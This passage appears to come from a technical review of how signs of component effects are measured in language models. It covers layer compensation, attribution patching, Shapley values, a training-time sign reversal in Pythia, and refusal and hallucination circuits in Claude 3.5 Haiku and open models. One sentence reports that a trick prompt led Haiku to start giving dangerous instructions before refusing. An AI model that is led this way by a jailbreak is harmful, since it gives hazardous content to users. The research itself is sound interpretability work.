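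Patrawala and colleagues tested whether the second layer responds to the first by scaling the first layer's contribution before passing it on. When they removed the contribution, the second layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing vector, the same kind of compensation that McGrath and colleagues saw. When they scaled the contribution up, the second layer's opposition grew roughly in proportion until the contribution reached double its normal size, then began to weaken. A small increase in a module's activity might therefore meet proportionally more resistance than a large one, and their effects on the output could even have different signs.

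Patrawala and colleagues propose that one layer adds several candidate features and the next, with more context, removes the wrong ones. In the number "1,808,202", for instance, a layer might add "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the first two. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, a layer's direct effect includes candidate features that the next layer removes.

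### Attribution and patching in reward models

A reward model gives a response a single score, which developers use to train a language model. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared two measures of importance in two such models, Skywork and ArmoRM. The first was attribution, the amount each attention or feed-forward layer writes towards the score. The second was the change in the score after patching in that layer's activations from a worse response to the same prompt. Each model has 64 of these layers, and Nadaf tested one pair of responses in each of three categories:

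| Category | Rank correlation in Skywork | Rank correlation in ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |

Nadaf ranked the layers by absolute values, so the negative correlations do not show that attribution and patching disagree in sign. For example, if one layer has an attribution of +5 and a patching effect of +1, and another has an attribution of −1 and a patching effect of −5, the size rankings are opposite but the signs agree for both layers. The software records signed values for both measures, so counting sign disagreements would be simple, but the paper doesn't report a count.

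Even the disagreement about size may partly reflect the method. On the helpfulness pair, Skywork's last feed-forward layer had the largest attribution, 5.60 points, but patching the late layers had almost no effect. Nadaf attributes this to compensation by parallel paths, but only normalisation follows the last feed-forward layer, so no later layer could have compensated for it. Another possible reason is that the software copies activations only up to the end of the shorter response. If the worse response was shorter, the better response's final token kept its original activation. The model reads the score from that token, so patching the last layer at earlier tokens could not have changed the score.

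### Why gradient estimates miss cancelling effects

Patching requires a separate run for every module, which is impractical for large models. With a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position to test. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from two ordinary runs and one gradient calculation:

estimated change = (a′ − a) · ∂y/∂a

Here a is the module's activation on the original prompt, a′ is its activation on the altered prompt, and the derivative comes from the original run. For a module with several units, the estimate is the sum of the products over its units. A positive estimate means that patching raises the output, which is the reverse of the sign convention for total effects above.

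Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two common situations in which the gradient-based estimate is far too small. One is saturation, where a head already gives one word nearly all its attention. Small changes then barely affect that attention, so the gradient is close to zero even when a full patch would redirect it. They fixed this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the rest of the network.

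The other situation is cancellation. Suppose patching a module has a direct effect of +1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.90, for a true total of +0.10. The gradient gets the direct effect right but is slightly off for the indirect effect, because later layers are nonlinear:

| Error in the indirect effect | Estimated indirect effect | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.90 | +0.10 |
| 10% too large | −0.99 | +0.01 |
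| 20% too large | −1.08 | −0.08 |

A 10% error in one path makes the total ten times too small, and a 20% error reverses its sign.

The improved method, AtP\*, breaks up the cancellation with a technique called GradDrop. It repeats the gradient calculation once for each of the model's L layers, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and combines the absolute values of the results:

score = (1 / (L − 1)) · Σ |estimate with layer ℓ blocked|, summed over all layers ℓ

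In the middle row of the table, if the model has four layers, the module is in the first, and the indirect effect passes only through the third, then blocking the first layer gives 0, because this also blocks the module itself. Blocking the second or fourth gives 0.01, and blocking the third leaves the direct effect of 1.00. The score is (0 + 0.01 + 1.00 + 0.01) / 3 = 0.34. This overestimates the true effect of 0.10, but the module is no longer easy to overlook.

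Kramár and colleagues tested the method on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. In one test on the largest, they looked at three neurons that the basic method had badly underestimated and GradDrop had recovered. For two of these, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as the total effect. These ratios use absolute values, so they don't show whether the signs agreed. A ratio of 5.35 fits a total effect of either +0.19 or −0.19 for a direct effect of +1.0, meaning that later layers cancelled either 81% or 119% of it. (The third neuron had no direct effect at all.)

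GradDrop therefore keeps modules from being overlooked but does not give their signs. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that the sign may be of interest but focus on magnitude. Their procedure can still provide the sign, because they use the scores only to choose candidates and then patch each one directly, which gives a signed result. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation tended to be specific to a particular pair of prompts.

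### Averaging over what else is intact

The effect of removing a module depends on which other modules are still working. The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, deals with this by averaging the module's effect over all subsets of the other modules. If v(S) is the logit when only the modules in subset S are intact and n is the number of modules, the Shapley value of module i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

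where the sum runs over every subset S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of modules in S. The first bracket is a weight that makes each subset size count equally. One gets the same result by adding the modules one at a time in every possible order and averaging the change when module i joins.

We can call the module from the opening example A and ignore the constant 3.0 from the rest of the network. The later head, N, subtracts 1.4 if A is present and does nothing otherwise. A third module, B, is a backup that adds 0.3 only if A is absent.

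| Other modules intact | Logit without A | Logit with A | Effect of A | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +1.0 | +1.0 | 1/3 |
| N | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 1/6 |
| B | +0.3 | +1.0 | +0.7 | 1/6 |
| N and B | +0.3 | −0.4 | −0.7 | 1/3 |

The weighted average gives Shapley values of +0.15 for A, −0.70 for N and +0.15 for B. These add up to −0.4, the difference between the network with all three modules and the network with none. Shapley values always add up to this difference, so they divide the joint effect among the modules without counting any of it twice.

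A now has a direct effect of +1.0, a total effect of −0.7 and a Shapley value of +0.15. The Shapley value is the right number for dividing credit, but it has the wrong sign for predicting what happens when A alone is removed from the intact network. B also has a positive Shapley value, although it does nothing in the intact network.

Shapley values can be calculated exactly only for small numbers of modules. The 144 heads of GPT-2 Small, for example, have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. *NeuroGame Transformer* (2026) makes the same point about tokens and estimates their Shapley values from a sample of orderings. Kramár and colleagues describe a related shortcut, which patches random sets of modules and compares the average result for sets with and without a given module. If every module has the same small chance of being in a set, the result stays close to the effect of patching that module alone.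 If that shared chance is instead drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 for each set, the expected result is the Shapley value.

### Shapley-type scores for heads in code models

A Shapley value describes a module's effect on the model's output only if the value function v measures that output. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) uses approximate Shapley values to decide which attention heads to delete, but its v measures how varied the heads' attention is, so the values don't show whether a head raises or lowers an answer's score. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) uses Shapley values to explain a separate classifier that predicts whether the model will be right.

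Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, also used a classifier, but then removed the heads it relied on. They studied three StarCoder2 models, which complete computer code. The classifier used the heads' attention patterns to predict whether a completion would be correct, with 55% to 70% accuracy depending on the task. The researchers calculated a SHAP value for each head, which is a Shapley value for its influence on the classifier's prediction. They then set growing numbers of heads to zero, starting with those with the most positive or most negative values, and tested each set of removals on 1,000 completions that the model had got right and 1,000 that it had got wrong.

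Removing a few of the heads with the most positive or most negative values improved accuracy. The largest model gained up to 271 correct answers out of 2,000, or 13.6 percentage points, when predicting the end of a line. The largest gain on text strings was 112 answers, in the smallest model. Removing more heads then made accuracy collapse until every answer was wrong. In the smallest model, which has 720 heads, this happened on text strings after the removal of 200 heads with positive values or 100 with negative values. Accuracy fell more gradually when the heads removed were random or had values near zero.

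Removing the heads with the most positive SHAP values increased accuracy at first, as did removing those with the most negative values, so the values do not give the sign of each head's contribution to correct answers. They correctly describe how a head's attention pattern changes the classifier's forecast, but a pattern can be evidence of a correct answer without helping to produce it. Katzy and colleagues suggest that the first removals resolve a competition between circuits and that accuracy collapses when the last working circuit breaks, but they say this needs more research.

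## A sign that reverses during training in Pythia models

Researchers usually measure a module's sign in a fully trained network, but the sign may have been different earlier in training. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) found such a reversal in Pythia models, using the indirect object task that Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2 Small. In this task, the correct name is "Mary" and the repeated name is "John". Pythia's developers released 154 checkpoints of each model, which are copies saved during training, so researchers can repeat an experiment on earlier versions of the same network.

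Dahiya and Blondin counted an answer as correct if "Mary" had a higher logit than "John", which makes chance 50%. The 160-million-parameter (160M) model began near chance, fell to 31.7% at step 2,000 of 143,000, and later rose to nearly 100%. The 410M and 1B models fell to 29.3% and 36.3%. Meanwhile, the 160M model's loss on ordinary text kept improving, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000, so the drop in accuracy was not visible in the loss.

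The dip also appeared in nine 160M models from *PolyPythias* (2025), a collection of Pythia models retrained with different random choices, so it is not specific to one training run. Their accuracy at the low point averaged 27.7%. But this accuracy compares two names that were both unlikely predictions. At the 160M low point, the repeated name averaged a probability of 2.4% and the correct name 1.2%, and the model's top prediction was neither name on almost 99% of prompts.

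### Disrupting the repeated name's second mention

To find where the wrong preference came from, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the residual stream at the second "John" in layers 3 to 5 with activations from a matching sentence that had a third name there, as in "Alice gave a drink to". They also tried random vectors of the same length as the originals, both at that position and at others. The table gives the change in the logit difference for the 160M model. A positive change means that the original activations were lowering the correct answer's logit relative to the wrong answer's.

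| Position | Replacement | Change at the low point | Change at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second "John" | From a matching sentence | +0.953 | −4.123 |
| Second "John" | Random | +0.920 | −4.126 |
| First "John" | Random | +2.152 | +2.079 |
| "Mary" | Random | −3.536 | −9.063 |
| Word after the first "John" | Random | −0.815 | −4.450 |

Random vectors, which contain no name, had nearly the same effect as activations from a matching sentence. The change therefore comes from losing the original information, not from inserting "Alice". Only the effect at the second "John" changed sign during training.

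Random vectors also make patches at the other positions informative, because they change the activations there. *Detection Without Suppression*, a workshop abstract that reports the same reversal, gives a change of exactly 0.000 for a patch at another position. That result is guaranteed for any position before the second "John", because the two sentences are identical up to there and the patch replaces the activations with identical ones.

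But the reversal at the second "John" mostly follows from the reversal in behaviour. Dahiya and Blondin balanced the order of the names, so only the second mention distinguishes the repeated name from the correct one. Without it, the average logit difference should be close to zero. It rose from −0.753 to +0.200 at the low point and fell from +3.790 to −0.333 at the end, so the change was positive at first and negative later. The experiment shows where the information is, but not which modules turn it into a preference for the wrong name.

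Being able to read the information from the activations doesn't settle that either. *Detection Without Suppression* reports that a linear classifier could tell from the activations at the second mention whether the name was repeated, with 99% accuracy during the dip and about 89% before any training. When Dahiya and Blondin subtracted a direction of this kind from the activations, the model's accuracy fell further, from 31.7% to as low as 23.0%, so the direction detects the repetition but doesn't make the model prefer the repeated name.

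### Choosing heads on some prompts and testing them on others

Dahiya and Blondin next looked for attention heads whose output at the last word hurt the correct answer. In such a search, choosing the heads and measuring their effect on the same prompts can easily produce a false result. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this mistake circular analysis, or "double dipping".

Suppose none of the 144 heads in the 160M model has any real effect, but chance variation between prompts gives each one an apparent effect with a standard deviation of 0.05. About 72 heads will look harmful, by 0.04 on average. If their effects are additive, replacing all 72 will seem to improve the logit difference by about 2.9, but the expected improvement on new prompts is zero.

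Dahiya and Blondin avoided this by using separate prompts for each step:

1. On the first set of prompts, they replaced one head at a time. They kept a head if replacing it raised both the correct name's probability and its lead over two other names.
2. On a second set, they ranked the remaining heads. They then froze the list, so no later result could change it.
3. They divided the remaining names and sentence templates into two groups with nothing in common, and used one group to calculate a replacement value for each head.
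4. On the other group, they replaced all the listed heads at once and recorded the change with its sign.

The frozen lists contain 21 heads at 160M, 17 of 384 at 410M and 22 of 128 at 1B. Dahiya and Blondin also trained another 160M model with more frequent checkpoints, and its list has 12 heads. The lists are as long as they were after the first step, so the ranking removed no heads and the evidence depends on the final test. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) similarly chooses its settings on one set of examples and tests its circuits on another.

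### A replacement that favours neither name

The replacement value can also distort the sign. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the wrong answer, "John", and researchers replace its output with one from another sentence, which adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct answer, "Mary". The logit difference rises by 1.0, but only half of that comes from removing the original output, and the rest comes from the replacement raising the logit of "Mary".

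For this reason, Dahiya and Blondin averaged each head's output over many sentences in which no name is repeated, with the names in both orders, so the average isn't specific to any one name. As *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains, replacing a head's output with its mean leaves the constant part of that output largely in place. The test therefore measures what the heads add in response to a particular prompt.

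The effects of mean replacement don't average out to zero here, because the measured output changes with the sentence. It is the "Mary" logit minus the "John" logit in one sentence and the reverse in another, so a head that always promotes the repeated name lowers the logit difference in both.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) warns that replacing a module's output with its mean is neutral only on average and can be a stronger intervention on some prompts than on others. At Pythia 2.8B's low point, replacing the outputs of early feed-forward blocks with outputs from matching prompts raised accuracy from 29.7% to 60.3%, but replacing them with their mean raised it only to 46.7%, still below chance.

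### The heads were harmful because they copied the wrong name

Replacing the listed heads improved the logit difference in all four models. Dahiya and Blondin also used a stricter measure, the three-name margin:

margin = logit of correct name − max(logit of repeated name, logit of an unrelated name)

The logit difference can rise just because the logit for "John" falls, even if a third name then overtakes "Mary". The margin rises only if the logit for "Mary" rises relative to the higher of the other two names' logits. The table gives both changes with 95% intervals.

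| Model at its low point | Change in logit difference | Change in three-name margin |
|---|---|---|
| 160M | +0.804 (0.529 to 1.132) | +0.501 (0.209 to 0.846) |
| 160M, trained separately | +0.180 (0.004 to 0.362) | +0.115 (−0.072 to 0.292) |
| 410M | +0.285 (0.179 to 0.388) | +0.226 (0.103 to 0.345) |
| 1B | +0.381 (0.165 to 0.640) | +0.139 (−0.064 to 0.404) |

On the stricter measure, two of the four intervals include zero. The intervals are rough because they rest on only three or four groups of sentence templates. The evidence that these heads favour the repeated name over the correct one is good for the 160M, 410M and 1B models but marginal for the separately trained model.

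Dahiya and Blondin also compared the chosen heads with 200 sets of other heads from the same layers, matched for where they attend and what they write. On a new set of prompts, replacing the chosen heads in the 160M model changed the logit difference by +1.092, while replacing the other sets changed it by between −0.023 and +0.056. This gap is less surprising given that the frozen list contains every head that passed the first step, so the comparison sets contain only heads that failed it. In the separately trained model, the largest change from a comparison set was +0.316, almost the same as the chosen heads' +0.319.

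A head could favour "John" without copying the name, for instance by promoting any name that occurs twice. To test this, Dahiya and Blondin changed only what the heads read at the first "John" and left the second unchanged. They substituted the vectors the heads would have read there if the sentence had contained the other name. In the 160M model, the logit of "John" fell by 2.03 and that of the substituted name rose by 2.26. The three-name margin improved by 0.21 to 0.97 across all four models, with every interval above zero. So the heads copy whichever name they read at that position.

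### What the same heads do later

Dahiya and Blondin kept the lists fixed and repeated the replacement at later checkpoints. Once the models had recovered, and at the end of training, the effect was much smaller and no longer consistently positive. A related test on the released 160M model replaced the heads' outputs with those from a sentence with a different first name. In this test, the group's effect changed sign, and the heads eventually helped the correct answer. The label "harmful" therefore applies to these heads at one stage of training, and a researcher who examined only the finished model could have classified them as supporting.

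Other heads lose their effect during training. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) tracked heads that continue repeated sequences, predicting B after A if A was followed by B earlier. Setting one group of three such heads in Pythia 1B to zero reduced accuracy by 10.2 percentage points when the ability first appeared, but made almost no difference at the end of training (+0.3 points).

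An earlier study of the same task in Pythia was more reassuring. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) found that individual heads often change roles but that the overall algorithm stays stable once it has formed. The two studies are compatible because Tigges and colleagues tested stability only at checkpoints where all the parts of the mature circuit were already present, and they included a head only if removing it reduced the logit difference. Those rules exclude both the early dip and any head that was lowering the logit difference.

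### The suppressing head that develops later

The models recover partly because another head learns to lower the repeated name's logit. Dahiya and Blondin took the final checkpoint, replaced each head's output with its mean, one head at a time, and chose the head whose replacement reduced the logit difference most. They then examined that head at earlier checkpoints.

The head's attention to the second "John" rose from less than 1% at the 160M low point to 85% a thousand steps later and 93% at the end. Over the same period, the head's direct effect on the logit of "John" fell from almost zero to −1.34 and then −6.22.

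Unlike the negative name movers in GPT-2 Small, this head supports the correct answer, because it makes the wrong name less likely. Tigges and colleagues suggest that Pythia's heads help because the model already predicts both names, and the heads make the one that occurs more often less likely.

Replacing the head cut the logit difference by 2.66 in the finished 160M model, 1.76 in the 410M model and 1.59 in the 1B model. These figures may be too high, because Dahiya and Blondin chose each head for having the largest effect. Accuracy stayed at 78%, 90% and 99%, so other parts of the network also support the correct name.

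A transplant provides separate evidence. Dahiya and Blondin copied the head's final weights into the model at its low point, left everything else unchanged, and ran the model normally. For the 160M model, the share of the eventual improvement that this recovered is

(0.849 − (−0.753)) / (3.790 − (−0.753)) = 35.3%.

| Model | Head's direct effect on "John", low point | Same, end of training | Logit difference at low point | With transplanted head | Improvement recovered |
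|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | −0.034 | −6.22 | −0.753 | +0.849 | 35.3% |
| 410M | −0.005 | −2.10 | −0.702 | +1.876 | 67.9% |
| 1B | −0.025 | −7.27 | −0.543 | +0.984 | 40.5% |

Transplanting one mature head was enough to make the average preference correct in all three models. Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads recovered between −4.7% and 10.7%, so mature weights alone don't explain the improvement. Making the early head's output 16 times larger also failed, leaving the 160M model at −0.535. The head had to learn a different computation, including where to attend, rather than just strengthen its existing one.

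### Other models and tasks

The full account, in which copying heads appear first and a suppressing head later, covers only the three Pythia models, but parts of it hold in other models. In Pythia 6.9B and 12B, disrupting the second mention changed the logit difference by +0.84 and +0.43 at the low point and by about −4 at the end of training. In two GPT-2 models trained independently at Stanford, replacing the first feed-forward block's output with its output on a sentence without repetition helped at step 1,500 (+1.12 and +1.47) and hurt at the end of training (−4.08 and −4.61). The heads that later suppressed the repeated name had almost no effect at step 1,500.

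There is less evidence from OLMo-1B, a model from another family. Disrupting the second mention changed the logit difference by only +0.04 at an early checkpoint, though the interval excluded zero. At the end of training, the change was −5.14. Dahiya and Blondin did not look for copying heads in OLMo or GPT-2.

The sign can also reverse when a model isn't performing worse than chance. When a Pythia model completes "The war lasted from the year 1723 to the year 17", it should choose a number above 23. In all three models, disrupting the activations at "23" improved the predictions at step 1,000 and worsened them at the end of training. This happened even in the 410M model, which was already right 55% of the time at step 1,000.

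They found no reversal on subject–verb agreement. Disrupting a distracting noun between the subject and the verb had a small positive effect throughout training (+0.020 early and +0.022 at the end). The heads responsible for agreement can still change during training. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) found that Pythia-1B comes to carry the subject's number mainly through a head in layer 13 instead of one in layer 15.

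It is unclear why copying comes first, but the mix of training examples may be enough to explain it. Dahiya and Blondin trained ten tiny transformers on sequences of three symbols. In 90% to 98% of the examples, the symbols were all different and the correct answer was the last symbol. In the rest, the first symbol appeared again at the end and the correct answer was the middle one. All ten models did worse than chance on the rarer examples for part of training, and in nine of them the effect of disrupting the repeated symbol changed from positive to negative.

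## Suppression that fails: unknown names in Claude 3.5 Haiku and forbidden words

The heads in the last few sections make names more or less likely in short test sentences. Opposing effects like these also help explain two mistakes that users of language models often see. A model may invent an answer about an unfamiliar person because some of its features suppress a refusal it should have given. It may also use a word the user has forbidden because it suppresses that word too weakly.

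### Signed edges between groups of features

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. It uses attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how parts of a model influence each other and the output on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

Single hidden units in language models often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate the feed-forward blocks using many more features. Like a hidden unit, a feature has an activation, but it is zero on most inputs, and the feature often responds to something a person can name, such as Texas. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

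An edge in the graph runs from a feature s to a later feature or a logit t, and its weight is

A(s → t) = a(s) · w(s, t),

where a(s) is the activation of s and w(s, t) is the connection between the two in the imitation network. This is the product of weight and activation that Sanger used in 1989, without the target's sign. Active features have positive activations, so a positive edge means that s promotes t and a negative edge means that s inhibits it. On a prompt about the sport Michael Jordan plays, for example, basketball features in a smaller model have positive edges to "basketball" and negative edges to "football".

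The edges into a feature add up to its input before the activation function. To make this sum exact, the researchers hold the attention patterns and the normalisation scale at their values on that prompt, and add a correction for what the features fail to reproduce. Influence can also run through several edges in a row, and the sign of that path is the product of its edges' signs, as with paths of weights.

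Even a simplified graph can contain hundreds of features, so the researchers group them by hand into "supernodes", which are modules in the sense used here. Ameisen and colleagues generally want the features in a supernode to promote each other and to have effects of the same sign on later features. Grouping features this way avoids much of the ambiguity about what "more of the module" means. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* automates the grouping by giving feature descriptions to another language model. On a task about capital cities, this method found a group for the intermediate reasoning step in 97 of 100 prompts. But features with similar descriptions can have opposite effects, so the signs of their edges still need checking.

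The simplification step can hide suppressive features. It scores each feature by the combined strength of its paths to the output, after either taking the absolute values of the edge weights or setting the negative ones to zero. If the negative weights are set to zero, a feature that only inhibits others gets a score of zero. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default. If a feature receives +5 from one source and −8 from another, its activation is zero and it doesn't appear, even though the inhibition may explain the model's answer.

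### A refusal that is active by default

To test Haiku on an unknown name, Lindsey and colleagues asked it which sport Michael Batkin plays. Given the question as plain text to complete, the model produced "Pickleball". In a chat, its response was an apology that it could not find a record of a sports figure with that name.

In the graph for the apology, features related to sports promote the name of a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them. The "can't answer" features are active by default because they receive positive edges from features that are active on chat prompts in general. "Unknown name" features also increase their activation, and these seem to be active by default whenever a name appears.

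When the question is about Michael Jordan, the model answers "Basketball", and the "can't answer" features are weak or inactive. The researchers compared the two prompts, traced the inputs to the "can't answer" features, and found negative edges from features for known names and known answers. The known-name and known-answer features therefore make an answer more likely by inhibiting the features that promote refusal. Without signs, the graph would show only a strong link between known answers and refusal, and a reader could easily conclude that the known-answer features promote refusal.

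The features that switch off the refusal are separate from those that supply the answer. For Jordan, features about him and general features for naming a sport both promote "basketball". If the known-answer features are active when the model lacks the fact, they switch off the refusal, and the general features promote a plausible guess.

This appears to happen when a user asks for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-wrote the study. Several of the known-name and known-answer features from the Jordan prompt were active on the Karpathy prompt, though more weakly, while none of the known-answer features were active on the Batson prompt.

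The researchers then changed the features in Haiku itself:

| Question | Features changed | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Known-answer features activated | Named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Jordan's sport | Known-answer features inhibited | Sometimes answered with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Jordan's sport | Unknown-name features activated | Did not refuse |
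| A paper by Batson | Known-answer features activated | Invented an answer |
| A paper by Karpathy | Known-answer features strongly inhibited | Eventually refused |

The sign of the known-answer features is well supported, because activating them removes refusals and inhibiting them produces doubt or a refusal. The evidence for the sign of the unknown-name features is weaker, because activating them was not enough to make the model refuse.

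The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activations, which Lindsey and colleagues take as evidence that they have found only part of the mechanism. They usually inhibit a group of features by setting its activations to a negative multiple of their original values. If the model responds linearly, changing an activation from a to −a moves the output in the same direction as setting it to zero, but twice as far. But a feature's activation is never negative in normal use, and a nonlinear model may respond differently to negative values.

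### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are successes. The circuit for unknown names is therefore good evidence about the prompts studied, but it doesn't show how often invented answers arise this way.

Fixing the attention patterns can also change the conclusion about a feature. A trick prompt led Haiku to begin giving dangerous instructions before refusing in a new sentence that began "However, I cannot". When the researchers set features for the start of a new sentence to zero and kept the attention patterns fixed, the model mostly still refused, but without the "However". When they let the attention patterns change, it continued with the instructions. Only the second test shows that these features support the refusal.

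The same prompt shows that the apparent sign of an effect can depend on which output is measured. One group of refusal features promoted "I", the usual first word of Haiku's direct refusals, but lowered the logit of "However". Measuring only "However" might suggest that the group works against refusing.

Ameisen and colleagues checked the graphs more broadly by removing features and measuring the effect on later ones. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graph. This is evidence that the graph identifies which features matter, but not that it gets their signs right, because the influence scores are unsigned. They also compared the direction in which a disturbance moves the activations in the imitation and in the real model. The cosine similarity was about 0.8 one layer later, and the match became much worse over further layers.

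### Answering and abstaining in open models

Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B also has features for known names. According to the forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, earlier interventions had found them only in English. The post reports entity features shared between languages in layers 4 to 10.

A model that detects an unknown name may still not refuse to answer. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction in a model's activations that perfectly separates invented names from real ones. On questions about invented names, this direction lowers the logits of words that begin a refusal, so it pushes the model towards making something up. This negative sign comes from splitting the logits into contributions, whereas Torop and colleagues found similarly inverted steering vectors by intervention.

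Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the choice between answering and abstaining in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They measured it before the model had written anything:

Δ = highest logit of a word that begins an answer − highest logit of a word that begins an abstention

A positive Δ predicts that the model will answer, and the sign of Δ matched what the model then wrote in 97.6% of cases. On average, Δ was zero or positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions. The share ranged from 11% in the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to 41% in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model.

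Nguyen and colleagues looked for the responsible heads and feed-forward blocks by giving each one a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. They trained all the gates together to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they added pressure to open or close the gates and found that a median of 5.2% stayed open or closed against that pressure. They called parts whose gates stayed open "commitment-promoting" and parts whose gates stayed closed "abstention-promoting".

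In most of the models, the parts that promoted commitment came earlier, and the later parts that promoted abstention often failed to outweigh them. This differs from the account of Haiku, in which refusal is the default and known names switch it off. Both accounts could be right, since the models differ and many of the unanswerable questions don't involve unfamiliar names.

But the labels don't give the sign of a part's effect, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. The training compares a part's contribution on the two kinds of question:

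| | Contribution to Δ, answerable | Contribution to Δ, unanswerable | Difference | Likely label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part A | −1 | −3 | +2 | Commitment-promoting |
| Part B | +1 | +3 | −2 | Abstention-promoting |

Part A always makes abstaining more likely, but its effect is stronger when the question is unanswerable, so training keeps its gate open. Part B always makes answering more likely, but its gate stays closed.

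A further intervention, amplification, supports only one of the two labels. Amplifying the commitment-promoting parts tenfold nearly eliminated abstentions on answerable questions, as expected if they favour answering. Amplifying the abstention-promoting parts by up to 1,000 times barely reduced the number of answers to unanswerable questions.

### Telling a model not to use a word

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, studied what happens when a prompt forbids the most natural answer. The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, and the 2,500 prompts had one-word answers, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. Each prompt came with and without the instruction not to use that word. (The figures here are from a revised version, for which Rana reran every experiment after finding errors in the original.)

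The model broke the rule in 5% of samples when the word's probability without the instruction was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was at least 0.8. In that upper range, Rana compared 465 prompts on which the model's most likely answer avoided the word with 438 on which it didn't. The table shows the last layer's contributions to the forbidden word's logit, from direct logit attribution:

| Part of layer 27 | Model obeys | Model uses the word |
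|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward block | +9.7 | +12.4 |
| Attention | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Total | +8.5 | +11.6 |

In failures, the feed-forward block has a larger effect and attention a smaller one. Without signs, we couldn't tell whether these changes offset each other. The signs show that both changes make the forbidden word more likely, because the block promotes it more and attention suppresses it less. The block accounts for about 2.8 of the 3.2 logits by which the totals differ.

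The positive totals are harder to interpret because they concern a single logit. The last layer adds 8.5 to the forbidden word's logit even when the model obeys, but if it adds 10 to every other logit, it makes the forbidden word less likely.

Compensation is a smaller concern here than usual, because only the feed-forward block can respond to the attention in the last layer.

Rana also used activation patching on 250 prompts, half of them failures. Rana ran the model with the instruction and, one layer at a time, replaced the residual stream at the final position with the stream from a run without the instruction. Patching layers 0 to 17 had almost no effect. On prompts where the model had obeyed, patching raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.24 at layer 26 and 0.38 at layer 27. On failures, patching lowered the probability by up to 0.15. Rana concludes that in failures the instruction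 had made the forbidden word more likely.

This conclusion depends on the mix of prompts. The patched failures were spread evenly over five ranges of initial probability, but 438 of all 624 failures fell in the top range. In that range, the instruction reduced the word's average probability from 0.94 to 0.86, even though the model still used the word. Patching after layer 27 restores the prediction made without the instruction, so on these prompts it would raise the average probability by 0.08 instead of lowering it. Overall, the instruction made the word more likely in only 27% of failures, compared with 13% of successes.

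Patching a single layer's attention output changed the probability by at most 0.10, and Rana did not patch the feed-forward blocks separately. The interventions therefore show that the late residual stream carries the instruction's effect, but the signs for the attention and feed-forward blocks in layer 27 come only from direct logit attribution.

The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so this difference in attention does not explain the failures.

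### Disabling heads one at a time

In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) found the signs of individual heads by disabling each of the more than 1,000 attention heads in Llama 3 8B Instruct, one at a time, on prompts telling the model not to mention a word. Most heads had almost no effect, but a few shifted the word's logit by up to 4, some upwards and some downwards. The researchers classified 26.7% of the heads as amplifying the forbidden word, 29.7% as suppressing it and 43.7% as neutral. The strongest suppressors were around layers 8 to 13 and the strongest amplifiers around layers 12 to 17.

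These signs describe each head's effect on the word, which may have little to do with the instruction. A head that copies any word from the prompt would count as an amplifier, and it might promote the word just as much after "do mention". Repeating the test on matching prompts without the prohibition would separate heads that respond to the prohibition from heads that act the same way without it.

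Mann and colleagues found mostly small effects from layer 20 onwards, while Rana found the largest differences in the last six layers. Both results could hold even if the models and prompts were the same, because disabling a head measures its total effect, whereas direct logit attribution measures only what each layer writes directly to the logit. For example, a head in layer 14 could raise the forbidden word's logit by activating a feed-forward block near the end of the model.

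### Promoting the right answer or suppressing the wrong one

A model completing "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" could follow the "not" by lowering the logits of amphibians or by raising those of other animals. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call these suppression and construction in *How Language Models Process Negation*. They looked for both in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using 648 pairs of prompts with and without a negation, each with one right and one wrong answer.

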